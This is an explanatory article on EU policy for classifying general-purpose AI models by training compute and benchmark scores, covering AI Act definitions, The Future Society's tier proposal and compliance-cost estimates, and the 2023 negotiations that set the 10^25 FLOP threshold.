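# Classifying general-purpose AI by training compute and benchmark scores: tiered definitions in EU policy

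## What is being classified, and what compute and test scores measure

A general-purpose AI (GPAI) model can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and developers can build it into many products. The large language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, divides GPAI models into two classes and imposes duties on their providers. A provider is the company or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market. Providers must generally keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of models in the upper class, called GPAI models with systemic risk, must also test for large-scale dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

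Regulators and policy groups have relied on two kinds of number to classify AI models. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model. A benchmark score measures a model's performance on a fixed set of test tasks that researchers use to compare models. Both numbers are proxies for how many different things a model can do and how well it does them, which are harder to measure.

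### A law organised by intended use

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared. The proposal treated AI as a product with a use, much as EU law treats machinery or toys. It banned a few uses, put heavy requirements on "high-risk" ones such as sifting job applications, required transparency for some others and placed no requirements on the rest. The rules for a system therefore depended largely on its intended purpose. *Article 3*, in the Commission's online text of the Act, defines this as the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

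The maker of a CV-sifting tool can look up its category under the AI Act, but the category of a model that drafts letters, writes code and summarises medical notes changes with how each customer uses it. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) traces the Act's separate treatment of general-purpose AI to this problem. Declaring a narrow purpose does not always settle the matter either. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin, 2023) gives the example of AI Dungeon, a video game built on a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 customised for fantasy role-play. Although role-play was the game's only declared purpose, players could use the rest of GPT-3's abilities through it with the right prompts.

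Problems such as language bias can enter during training, long before the firms that build the final products are involved, and the European Parliament wanted providers to deal with them at that stage. The question became urgent after ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022 and had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted a draft definition of general-purpose AI (GPAI) in December 2022, and Parliament adopted its own position in June 2023. Negotiators agreed on a compromise on 8 December 2023 after a 36-hour session, giving GPAI models their own chapter. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers, explains that the rules for GPAI models apply whatever the eventual use, unlike the rules for AI systems, which depend on the context of use.

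The law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024 and entered into force on 1 August. The duties for GPAI models applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, as Xinhua reported in *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change the definition of a GPAI model. As a result, the GPAI chapter, which lawmakers added late and which concerns a model's capabilities, became enforceable before most of the high-risk rules around which the Commission had built its proposal.

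### Foundation models, GPAI models, GPAI systems and generative AI

Writers on AI policy often use these four terms as if they meant the same thing.

Researchers at Stanford University introduced the term *foundation model* in 2021 for a model that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. In older practice, each task needed its own labelled data and its own model. Gstrein and colleagues give the example of a brain-tumour detector that worked well on scans from one medical centre and markedly worse on similar scans from another. Parliament's 2023 text defined foundation models, but the final Act does not.

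The term *general-purpose AI model* replaced it in law. The new term covers much the same models, but defines them more by what they can do than by how developers made them.

*General-purpose AI system* refers to a product. Under Article 3(66) it is an AI system that rests on a GPAI model and can itself serve a variety of purposes. What turns a model into a system is the addition of further components, such as a user interface, according to a recital quoted in the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025). (The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises GPAI models. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law, which guide its reading without being rules themselves.)

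GPT-4 and ChatGPT show the difference between a model and a system. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is a model, meaning a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that a computer uses to work out likely continuations of a text. ChatGPT is a system, with a website and apps, user accounts, stored conversations, safety filters and a model underneath. It launched on GPT-3.5 and later offered GPT-4 under the same product name. Other products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat, also used GPT-4. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by its research service, lists "OpenAI's GPTs", and not ChatGPT, as examples of GPAI models.

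*Generative AI system* describes a product by its output: text, images, sound or video. ChatGPT is both generative and general-purpose. A railway company's chatbot that can only answer questions about tickets is also generative, but it is not a general-purpose system because it serves a single purpose, even if it runs on GPT-4. The two categories still overlap heavily, and *Recital 99* of the AI Act gives large generative models as a typical example of GPAI models. Confusing the terms would have applied rules meant for general-purpose model providers to many more companies. In *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023), The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, counted more than 400 providers of generative AI systems and roughly 20 providers of the underlying general-purpose models.

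The compute thresholds in EU policy apply to models. A company that adds a chat interface to someone else's model does not increase that model's training compute.

### The words of Article 3(63)

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a GPAI model as one that displays "significant generality", is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and that others can integrate into "a variety of downstream systems or applications". The definition applies however the provider releases the model, but it excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

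Almost none of this is measurable as written. The wording gives no unit for "significant" and no pass mark for "competently". Uuk and colleagues point out that a crude autocomplete program could in principle finish a complex report, only badly, so some standard of quality is unavoidable. Whether a model can do "a wide range of distinct tasks" is also hard to measure, because the same model could do thousands of distinct tasks on one list and dozens on another. O*NET, a database of occupations, lists about 19,500 work tasks, with "recommending" economic policies and "advising" on them as separate entries. A coarser O*NET list has about 300 activities, and BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models, has 213 tasks. Start-ups had similar trouble with the broader wording of an earlier draft. In a survey that Uuk and colleagues cite, 45% said their systems were general-purpose and 13%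 could not tell.

A provider can check some parts of the definition. It knows whether it has released the model and whether it used self-supervision, a training method in which the model learns by predicting missing or upcoming pieces of the data, without human labels. But these parts exclude very little, because the Act mentions self-supervision only as an example ("including where") and almost any model can go into a variety of products.

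Recital 98 comes closest to setting a numerical threshold. Under it, models with at least a billion parameters, trained by self-supervision on "a large amount of data", should count as general. Parameters are easy to count, but the recital does not specify how much data is large, as the AI Office noted. The European Commission addressed this in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). It judged a precise list of tasks to be unfeasible and instead used training compute, which combines the number of parameters and the quantity of data into one figure that providers can estimate reasonably easily. The same passage calls compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

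### Training compute: a count of operations

Computers store most non-whole numbers in floating point, a digital version of scientific notation. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single step of arithmetic on such numbers, such as multiplying 3.7 by 2.1. Training a neural network consists almost entirely of these multiplications and additions, and training compute is the total number of these operations.

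That total is easy to confuse with the speed chip makers advertise, which is measured in operations *per second* and usually written FLOPS or FLOP/s. The two differ in the same way as kilometres and kilometres per hour. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a rated speed of roughly 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training. At that rate, one chip would need 10^8 seconds, a little over three years, to perform 10^23 operations, and a thousand chips would need about 28 hours. Real training runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. A legal threshold in FLOP therefore doesn't depend on how fast the provider's hardware is or how long the run lasts. Deciding which operations to count is harder and has its own rules.

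Amounts of training compute are so large that they are usually written as powers of ten. 10^23 is a 1 followed by 23 zeros, and each step up in the exponent multiplies by ten, so 10^25 is a hundred times 10^23 and 10^26 is a thousand times 10^23. 5 × 10^24 is half of 10^25. Small differences in the exponent can mean large differences in cost. In its questions and answers, the Commission put the cost of a 10^25 training run at tens of millions of euros, citing a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI.

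### MMLU: a multiple-choice exam

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is the test that comes up most in this debate. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published it in 2020 in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. It has nearly 16,000 questions, each with four options and one correct answer, in 57 subjects ranging from elementary mathematics and US history to professional law and medicine. Many of the questions came from practice exams that were free to read online.

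In the original procedure, the tester shows the model a line naming the subject, up to five sample questions with their answers, and then the real question with its options labelled A to D. The model assigns a probability to each of the four letters as the next piece of text, and the most likely letter counts as its answer. The score is the percentage of questions answered correctly, so a model with 10,500 right answers out of 14,000 scores 75%. Later testers have varied the prompt wording, the number of sample questions and the method of averaging across subjects, which can change a score slightly.

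Blind guessing on four-option questions yields an average score of 25%, so the scale effectively starts there. If a model can answer a share *k* of the questions without guessing and guesses the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. A score of 40% then corresponds to answering only a fifth of the questions without guessing, and 62.5% corresponds to half.

Hendrycks and colleagues gave two human reference points for MMLU. Online workers without specialist training scored 34.5%, and experts would score an estimated 89.8%. No panel of experts sat the whole exam. The researchers based the estimate on 95th-percentile scores where real exam results existed and on educated guesses elsewhere. "Expert level" on MMLU therefore means something like the performance of a different strong specialist in each subject, not that of any single person.

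MMLU covers 57 subjects, but all of them pose the same task, answering multiple-choice questions in text. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of "a wide range of distinct tasks" than it would be if each subject posed a different task. A model that only generates images cannot take the test. The best language models now score so near the top that the test hardly separates them, and some of the answers in its key are wrong.

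### Why more compute has tended to bring higher scores

During training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the right answer more likely. A model can store more patterns if it has more parameters, and training on more text exposes it to more of them, including facts and forms of argument that turn up in exams. Increasing either requires more arithmetic, and total compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text.

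Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how training compute affects language models' prediction error in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). The error fell smoothly as compute grew, roughly in proportion to *C*^−0.05, where *C* is the compute, provided the developer divided it well between model size and data. Under that formula, ten times the compute cuts the error by about 11%, and halving the error takes about a million times the compute. The policy thresholds sit at whole powers of ten because doubling the compute changes the error little.

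Despite the title, these are regularities that researchers observed in one family of models, and they may not hold for the next. The relationship between prediction error and exam scores is even less reliable. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-3, the three smaller ones scored between 24.9% and 26%, about what guessing would produce, and the largest scored 43.9%. Extrapolating from the three smaller models would not have predicted that improvement. Uuk and colleagues call such jumps emergence, and note that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP may be able to do tasks that one trained with 10^20 FLOP cannot, but that no one can predict which tasks.

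Models trained with equal compute can also perform differently. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute budget as their earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and was trained on over four times as much text. It scored about 67.5% on MMLU, compared with Gopher's 60%, but a compute threshold would have treated the two alike. The AI Act allows for this kind of progress. Its Recital 111 describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and calls for the threshold to change as algorithms and hardware improve and for benchmarks to supplement it.

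### The recurring compute lines

Four values recur, three of them from EU policy. The fourth, 10^26, comes from the United States, where President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used it to decide which developers had to report to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses the same figure, which is also a candidate for a higher EU threshold.

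| Training compute | Compared with 10^23 | Document | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | one tenth | AI Office consultation paper, April 2025 | Proposed lower line for GPAI models, later dropped |
| 10^23 FLOP | equal | European Commission guidelines, July 2025 | Indicative criterion for a GPAI model, together with the type of output |
| 10^25 FLOP | 100 times | AI Act, Article 51(2), 2024 | Presumption that a GPAI model poses systemic risk |
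| 10^26 FLOP | 1,000 times | US Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Reporting line, revoked in January 2025 |

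## The Future Society's three-tier proposal of 2023

In September 2023, while the EU institutions were negotiating the AI Act, The Future Society proposed a law with three tiers. Its blueprint, *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown*, placed generative AI systems in the lowest tier and divided general-purpose models into two higher tiers, Type-I and Type-II, with cutting-edge models in Type-II.

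### The tiers and their providers

The lowest tier covered products, and the other two, Type-I and Type-II, covered models. A firm that built a writing assistant on another company's model therefore belonged in the lowest tier, and training compute could help only to separate Type-I from Type-II.

The group counted more than 400 providers of generative AI systems, about 14 providers of Type-I models and about 10 providers of Type-II models. Six companies had models of both types, about eight had only Type-I models and about four had only Type-II models, which makes about 18 model providers in all.

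Under the blueprint, providers of Type-II models would have had to meet every requirement, Type-I providers a subset, and providers of generative AI systems a smaller subset still. The AI Act later adopted the same arrangement for its two classes of model, as the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* shows. With cumulative duties, misclassifying a model affects only the extra duties, because the basic ones apply in either tier.

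The blueprint also included measures on enforcement, open-source models, combinations of models and the chain of companies between a model's developer and its final users. Open-source models are difficult for any tier scheme because a developer cannot take back published parameters, even if a regulator later moves the model up a tier. Combinations are also difficult because several Type-I models linked together in one product may do work that none of them could do alone, yet each still has the training compute of a Type-I model.

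### From risk to generality to compute

The Future Society justified the tiers by differences in risk. It identified seven challenges that arise mostly with general-purpose and generative AI, including misuse, the concentration of power and generalisation (applying what a model learned in training to new cases). It argued that Type-I models pose different and more severe challenges than generative AI systems, and that Type-II models pose different and more severe challenges still.

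It then needed a property of models that rises and falls with these challenges, and it chose generality. The blueprint's summary claims that generality "predicts quite well how risky" a model is. There are good reasons to expect some connection, since a model with more abilities gives malicious users more to work with and its developer more behaviour to test before release. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) similarly argues that more capable models bring greater risks to society because many capabilities, such as automated hacking, are dual-use, meaning that they serve harmful purposes as well as useful ones.

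Generality is the range of tasks a model can do, but some dangers depend on how well it does a particular task. A model that only designs proteins has very little generality, yet it might still help someone make a toxin. A model that performs hundreds of tasks badly is general but not very dangerous. The name "Type-II" covers both range and skill, since a cutting-edge model usually does more tasks than its predecessors and does them better.

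Generality has no agreed unit, so the group proposed training compute as an approximation. It reasoned that companies have the figure readily available and can predict it because compute is a major part of a model's cost. A developer has to buy or rent chips before training starts, and can work out from the planned run which tier the finished model will fall into. Test scores aren't available until there is a model to test.

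Each approximation loses some information, and the losses compound. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that capabilities are already an imperfect proxy for risk and that compute is a step further away, which makes it "only a very imperfect proxy for risk". Suppose that the correlations between generality and risk and between compute and generality were both 0.8. In a linear model where compute is related to risk only through generality, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Compute would then account for about 41% of the variation in risk (0.64 squared), compared with 64% for generality. The correlations are invented, but the loss would occur with any values below 1.

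*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* concludes that compute should not feed directly into high-stakes decisions about which risks are acceptable. Sorting models into tiers is a more modest use of compute. If a harmless model is placed in the top tier, its provider has to do some unnecessary testing. It is more serious if a dangerous model escapes the strictest duties because it needed little compute. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a later tier proposal, addresses this by treating compute as "a floor, not a ceiling". It estimates capability from compute, benchmark scores and tests for dangerous abilities, and assigns a system the highest tier that any of its four criteria indicates. A small model could therefore reach the top tier on its test results, and poor results would not remove a large model from it.

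The Future Society presented compute as a provisional measure, which regulators would update until better ones became available. A tier for cutting-edge models especially needs such updates, because a model is cutting-edge only relative to others, while a compute threshold is fixed. If developers keep spending more on training, ordinary models will eventually pass any fixed threshold. Better training methods also allow a model below the threshold to match older ones above it. Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), published a month after the blueprint, was more sceptical, warning that thresholds chosen in such a young field might be poor proxies for risk.

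### Where a compute threshold would have fallen

The blueprint's summary gives no FLOP figure for either type of model and mentions no benchmark. According to The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), the thresholds under discussion in Brussels in December 2023 ranged from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP, a factor of 100,000. The analysis also includes a count of the private sector's largest models, which can be used to check the effects of different thresholds.

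| Training compute | Private-sector models, December 2023 | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 0 | None |
| 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP | 2 | OpenAI and, subject to confirmation, Inflection |
| 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP | 8 | Anthropic, Baidu, Google, Inflection, Microsoft and OpenAI |

None of these thresholds yields a top tier with ten providers. The tier would have had no companies at 10^26 FLOP, two at 10^25, and six at 10^24. Those six companies had ten models between them. If compute alone determined the tier, and the September and December counts covered the same kinds of provider, the threshold for Type-II must have been below 10^24 FLOP. Otherwise, the September count may have included universities or public laboratories, or the group may also have used its own judgement of what the models could do.

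The Act's threshold for its upper class is 10^25 FLOP. On the December count, that class would have started with two companies, compared with ten providers in the blueprint's top tier. Some groups now want to divide the largest models further. The Centre for Future Generations has called on the Commission to prepare a third tier above the existing two, with a higher compute threshold and a presumption of "severe systemic risk".

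### What compliance would have cost

The December study appeared shortly before the last round of negotiations between Parliament, the Council and the Commission. By then, much of the debate was about whether binding rules would burden AI developers. The Future Society tried to quantify that burden using the strictest text under negotiation, Article 28b of Parliament's version.

Article 28b applied to every provider of a foundation model, including those that released their models under open-source licences, and its requirements did not vary with training compute. Providers had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks with the help of independent experts, check their data sources for bias, and test models for safety, predictability and cybersecurity. They also had to limit energy use, write technical documentation, run a quality management system and register the model in an EU database.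 The group reasoned that complying with the final law would cost no more than complying with Article 28b.

The study estimated the total investment behind a model and then the extra cost of compliance as a share of that investment. It started with GPT-4, whose training compute it put at about 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP. It assumed that OpenAI had needed 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips at $12,500 each, or about €289 million in total. A second estimate, based on OpenAI's reported spending on computing and data in 2022, came to €259 million, and the study used the higher figure. Networking and other hardware added €124 million, a year of salaries €41 million and electricity nearly €2 million, for a total of about €457 million. For other sizes of model, the study scaled hardware and electricity in proportion to compute and left salaries unchanged.

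At 10^24 FLOP this gave an investment of €60.7 million. The compliance bill for such a model had three parts:

- **Internal evaluation, €362,500.** Five additional employees would work for three months. Three of them would be operations or legal staff on €200,000 a year, and two would be researchers on about €425,000, the highest salary the group found in a job advertisement, which was one of Anthropic's.
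- **External evaluation, €101,162.** One round would take a month and cost about €92,000. Ten days of outside experts at $3,000 a day account for about €27,600 of that, the provider's own supporting staff for €34,400 and a flat fee for €30,000. The study expected one model in ten to fail and need a second round, which raises the average by a tenth.
- **Documentation and quality management, €360,000.** This figure came from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment, which had estimated up to €30,000 for the documents and about €330,000 for the management system.

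These compliance costs total €823,662, which is 1.36% of the €60.7 million investment. The share is 1.34%, the study's published figure, if the compliance costs are added to the investment.

The study assumed longer and more frequent evaluations for larger models. Each tenfold increase in compute lengthened the internal evaluation by a third. The chance of failing the first external evaluation rose from 10% at 10^24 FLOP to 50% at 10^25 and 90% at 10^26. At 10^26, each round would also take three months. The cost of documentation stayed the same.

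| Model | Total investment | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €60.7 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €234.5 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| GPT-4 | €456.5 million | €1.03 million | 0.22% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €1,992.5 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

Investment grows about 33-fold from the smallest of these models to the largest, while compliance costs grow only 1.7-fold, so compliance costs fall steeply as a share of investment. The Future Society called the costs negligible. It recommended stricter binding requirements for models trained with 10^24 FLOP than those then under negotiation, and expressed "great confidence" that these requirements would not hinder innovation.

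### How well the cost figures hold up

The percentages depend heavily on using total investment as the denominator. Total investment includes the full purchase price of the chips, which a company can use for years. A developer that trains five models on the same chips buys the hardware once but pays for five sets of evaluations. The group defended its choice by arguing that raising capital is the main obstacle for developers, and that cloud companies often had no cluster large enough to rent for such a run. It also argued that compliance is an investment, since it improves a company's reputation and its access to business customers.

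Compliance looks more expensive when compared with the cost of the training run alone. The Commission estimated that a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost tens of millions of euros, well below the study's €234.5 million. At €50 million, for example, the compliance cost of €0.98 million would be about 2% of the cost of the run. If the cost of a run falls in proportion to compute, a run of 10^24 FLOP would cost €5 million, and the compliance cost of €823,662 would be about 16% of that. Neither comparison includes the salaries of the people who build the model, so both overstate compliance's share of a company's whole budget.

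The study's own figures also have a problem with salaries. The €41 million is half of what OpenAI reportedly spent on staff in 2022, and the study applied it to models of every size. It makes up 2% of the investment at 10^26 FLOP but 68% at 10^24. A start-up training a model of 10^24 FLOP might employ far fewer people than OpenAI. Without salaries, the investment at that size falls to €19.3 million and the compliance share rises to 4.3%.

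Some of the assumptions about compliance staff raise the cost estimate. The Future Society used San Francisco salaries, which it estimated to be two to three times as high as European ones, and counted the five evaluators as additions to the large developers' existing safety-testing teams. Other assumptions lower the estimate. It has no separate entry for checking data sources, logging energy use or registering the model, and it omits the cost of retraining a model that fails its evaluation and the income lost while a release is delayed. The group also assumed that every model would pass on the second attempt. It took the documentation figure from estimates for high-risk systems, assuming that the lighter demands of Article 28b would offset the greater complexity of a general-purpose model. The group acknowledged that scarce data and the lack of technical standards for Article 28b at the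 time limited its estimates.

The Future Society was also campaigning for one side. It had published its own tiered scheme three months earlier, and in the study it dismissed some rival proposals as having "unreasonably high thresholds". A developer arguing against regulation would probably have chosen a smaller denominator and a longer list of costs. But the group published its assumptions, so anyone can change them and repeat the calculation.

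For the largest models, the conclusion holds under almost any reasonable change in assumptions. If compliance cost ten times the study's estimate, it would still be 0.7% of the investment at 10^26 FLOP. At 10^24 FLOP, the same error would raise the cost to €8.2 million, or nearly 14% of the investment. The study's numbers are therefore least secure for models of the size at which The Future Society recommended stricter rules.

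## How rival proposals became the AI Act's two classes

Parliament and the Council entered the autumn of 2023 with conflicting positions. Parliament's Article 28b placed duties on every foundation model, regardless of size, while the Council's text covered only finished systems that customers might put to high-risk uses. Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency, had to find a compromise for the trilogue, the three-way negotiation between Parliament, the Council and the Commission. It proposed tiers, and the debate turned to what should determine a model's tier. Between mid-October and early December, governments, companies and researchers variously proposed training compute, user numbers, test scores, openness and market impact.

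### Spain's three tiers

The presidency described its plan in a 17 October note to the member states' ambassadors, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The basic tier covered all foundation models. Their providers would document the model and its training, run benchmark tests, give information to the firms building on the model and let those firms test it.

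A stricter tier was for "very capable" models, whose abilities went beyond the state of the art and which even their developers might not fully understand. The presidency conceded that nobody yet had the tools to predict or measure such abilities, so it used training compute as a proxy, as researchers were doing. It suggested a threshold at the level expected of the best models of 2024 and 2025 but gave no figure, and it warned that the research behind the idea covered only language models. A provider whose model reached the threshold would have to notify the planned AI Office but could argue that the model was not very capable. The Office could also add models below the threshold to the tier, for example after a warning from scientists. Providers in this tier would have to assess and reduce risks, accept independent audits and submit to red-teaming, in which outside testers vetted by the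 Office would attack a model to find its weaknesses.

The remaining tier covered products: general-purpose AI systems "at scale", meaning those with at least 10,000 registered business users or 45 million registered end users. Their providers would also need outside red-teaming and risk assessment. The draft put both numbers in square brackets to mark them as unsettled. They match the user thresholds in the Digital Markets Act, the EU's 2022 law on dominant online platforms.

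The two upper tiers were based on different ideas of what makes AI dangerous. One would have covered very capable models, even those with few customers, and the other would have covered systems used at scale, even a popular chatbot built on a modest model.

After the trilogue of 24 October, the negotiators seemed close to agreeing on tiers but disagreed about who should set the criteria. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), a law firm's account of the talks, the Council wanted the Commission to set them within 18 months of the Act's entry into force, while Parliament wanted them in the Act itself. DLA Piper's *EU AI Act update* (2023) reports that the criteria under discussion included training data size, number of parameters, computing resources and benchmark performance.

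### Objections to the compute line

Google argued that more compute means more capability only while the model's architecture, training algorithm and data stay the same, and developers keep changing all three. The comparison of Gopher and Chinchilla supports this. But the argument is a reason to revise the compute threshold regularly and to keep a way of classifying capable models that fall below it, and the presidency had planned for both.

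Google also argued that compute cannot measure risk, because two models trained with equal compute are not equally safe if only one developer checks its data for bias and tests its model for safety. This is true, but a tier only determines which developers have to do the testing. Under the Spanish plan, the developer that skipped these steps would have had to do much of what the other did by choice.

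Google preferred to classify models by performance tests, which it compared to crash tests for cars. But crash tests have settled procedures, and EU rules first use features such as a vehicle's weight and number of seats to decide which tests it must pass. Google called AI benchmarks "very nascent" and predicted that any written into law would soon be out of date. It wanted voluntary codes or similar forums to work out the details, which would have left the tier without a boundary until then.

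Tests take a model's safety features into account. Google counted this as an advantage, but it is a weakness when sorting models into tiers. A model with a dangerous ability blocked by a good filter could appear harmless in tests and be placed in the lower tier, where its provider would have no duty to keep the filter working.

European start-ups also objected. The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a joint statement with the German AI companies Aleph Alpha, Lengoo and Nyonic, accepted tiers but rejected compute as the measure. The signatories saw no correlation between FLOP and a model's capabilities, and expected a fixed threshold to need constant updating and to be easy to get around. However, they had read FLOPS as operations per second, which measures hardware speed and reveals little about a model. The presidency was proposing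 a threshold based on total operations, which loosely track capability. The signatories were right about updating, and later drafts gave the Commission power to change the threshold.

The Forum proposed sorting models by openness instead. A provider that published its model, its risk documentation and a guide to responsible use would have had no further duties, while closed models would have faced outside red-teaming and audits. Openness helps outsiders find faults, but it doesn't make a dangerous ability less dangerous, and a provider cannot take back a model once it is published. The law professor Philipp Hacker (2023) drew the opposite conclusion in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*. He argued that anyone who can download a model can easily strip out its safety layers, and recommended banning open release for models trained with as little as 10^23 FLOP.

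Bas (2023), in *RCG Position Paper*, written for the science-policy organisation Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, also supported using compute. He proposed a tier of "frontier models" starting at 10^24 FLOP, a level that only seven models had then passed. He argued mainly that compute correlates strongly with performance and is easy to measure, and that a narrow tier would spare small providers while justifying tougher duties for the few firms inside it. He expected that better algorithms would be a reason to lower the threshold, because they would make the same abilities available with less compute, and that regulators' growing understanding of existing models would be a reason to raise it.

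Bas acknowledged that performance on many individual tasks follows compute less closely than overall performance does, and that larger models do worse on some tasks. Narrow systems for drug discovery or writing malware can also be dangerous with little compute. He cited an estimate that the cost of compute halves about every 30 months, which would make a given training run ten times cheaper in roughly eight years. He therefore wanted other benchmarks used alongside compute, and a public authority to reset the threshold periodically.

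### Users and market impact

Google also wanted to drop the tier for systems at scale. It argued that user numbers change and aren't known until after release, and that a few users in a critical sector could cause more harm with one model than millions of people using another for trivial tasks. But Google accepted that wider deployment might raise the probability of harm from known risks, which was much of the presidency's case for the tier.

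Researchers at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models went further than the presidency in this direction. In a proposal published on 1 December, Stanford CRFM kept two tiers of model but based the upper one on demonstrated impact in society. They listed seven possible measures:

- paying customers
- applications built on the model
- high-risk applications built on it
- users of all those applications
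- users of the high-risk ones
- high-risk fields in which the applications operate
- queries sent to the model

Every developer knows how many paying customers it has, but most of the other figures would require new reporting. The researchers suggested that makers of high-risk systems declare which models they used, much as scientific papers cite earlier work. Regulators could then count the high-risk systems that use a model, even if anyone could download it.

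Impact is closer to what many regulators care about than compute is. A biased model does more damage in a thousand recruitment tools than in one, so regulators can reasonably wait for evidence of use when harms spread with use. But if a model could help someone build a weapon, a single user might be enough to cause serious harm, and a rule based on impact would apply too late. The Stanford researchers left the threshold to the AI Office. They also accepted that the law might fall back on other measures if no satisfactory measure of impact existed by the time the law applied. They offered the scheme as possible common ground between the negotiators and said it was not their view of ideal regulation.

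### The revolt against tiers

On 9 November, representatives of several governments told a Council working party that they opposed any rules for foundation models. According to Taylor Wessing, Parliament's representatives reportedly left two hours early because there was nothing more to discuss. France, Germany and Italy led the opposition, under pressure from Aleph Alpha and the French start-up Mistral, which feared falling further behind American and Chinese rivals.

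France, Germany and Italy set out their position in a joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI, so the law should regulate applications, not the technology itself. Developers of foundation models would have to publish model cards, short documents giving details such as the number of parameters, intended uses, known limits and the results of bias studies and security tests. Codes of conduct would cover other matters, and the EU would consider penalties only after developers repeatedly broke the codes and failed to correct the problem. The governments called this "mandatory self-regulation" and opposed a two-tier approach.

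The governments took that last position even though strict duties for only the most powerful models would have fallen mainly on American companies. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* reports that they worried customers would trust smaller European providers less if binding rules applied only to the large ones. The compromise text of 6 December partly addressed this concern by letting providers outside the upper class volunteer to join the full code of practice.

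Hacker also rejected the broader case for leaving models unregulated. If a model has a flaw, he argued, its developer can fix it once, while the firms building on it would have to fix it a thousand times. Economists call such a developer the least-cost avoider. Hacker cited The Future Society's cost study as evidence that even Mistral and Aleph Alpha could afford basic safety work. Stanford CRFM added that model providers often have more bargaining power than their customers, who may be unable to obtain the information they need. These arguments support regulating models for faults inside them, but the three governments were right that the law has to regulate the use when, for example, an employer uses a sound model to reject job applicants unfairly.

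Parliament would accept a code of conduct only alongside binding basic duties, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. On 19 November the Commission circulated a compromise that included model cards and codes of practice but kept a stricter tier for models with systemic risk, initially identified by compute. The compromise also replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model".

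### From 10^26 to 10^25 in eight days

The presidency turned the Commission's compromise into a draft law in a note of 28 November, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which has the same title as the presidency's October note. A revised version, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*, followed on 6 December, the first day of the final trilogue.

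| | 17 October | 28 November | 6 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Two tiers of model and one of systems at scale | Two classes of model | Two classes of model |
| Compute line for the upper class | No figure | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| User numbers | Separate tier at 10,000 business users or 45 million end users | 10,000 business users also put a model in the upper class | One of several criteria for individual decisions |
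| Benchmarks | To be developed later | A means of judging capability, with no test named | The same, with more detail on what to assess |
| How the Commission updates the thresholds | Implementing acts | Implementing acts | Delegated acts |

The tier for systems at scale was gone by 28 November, but its figure of 10,000 business users remained as a second automatic trigger for the upper class, alongside compute. By 6 December compute was the only automatic trigger, and its threshold had fallen from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP. The text does not explain these two changes, but they make sense together. By The Future Society's count, no private-sector model had yet passed 10^26 FLOP, so removing the user trigger without lowering the compute threshold would have left the upper class empty at the start.

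A July 2023 paper had already suggested the higher figure, 10^26 FLOP, as a simple test for dangerous capabilities, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the deal. The analysis finds it unclear how the Act's lower figure relates to such capabilities.

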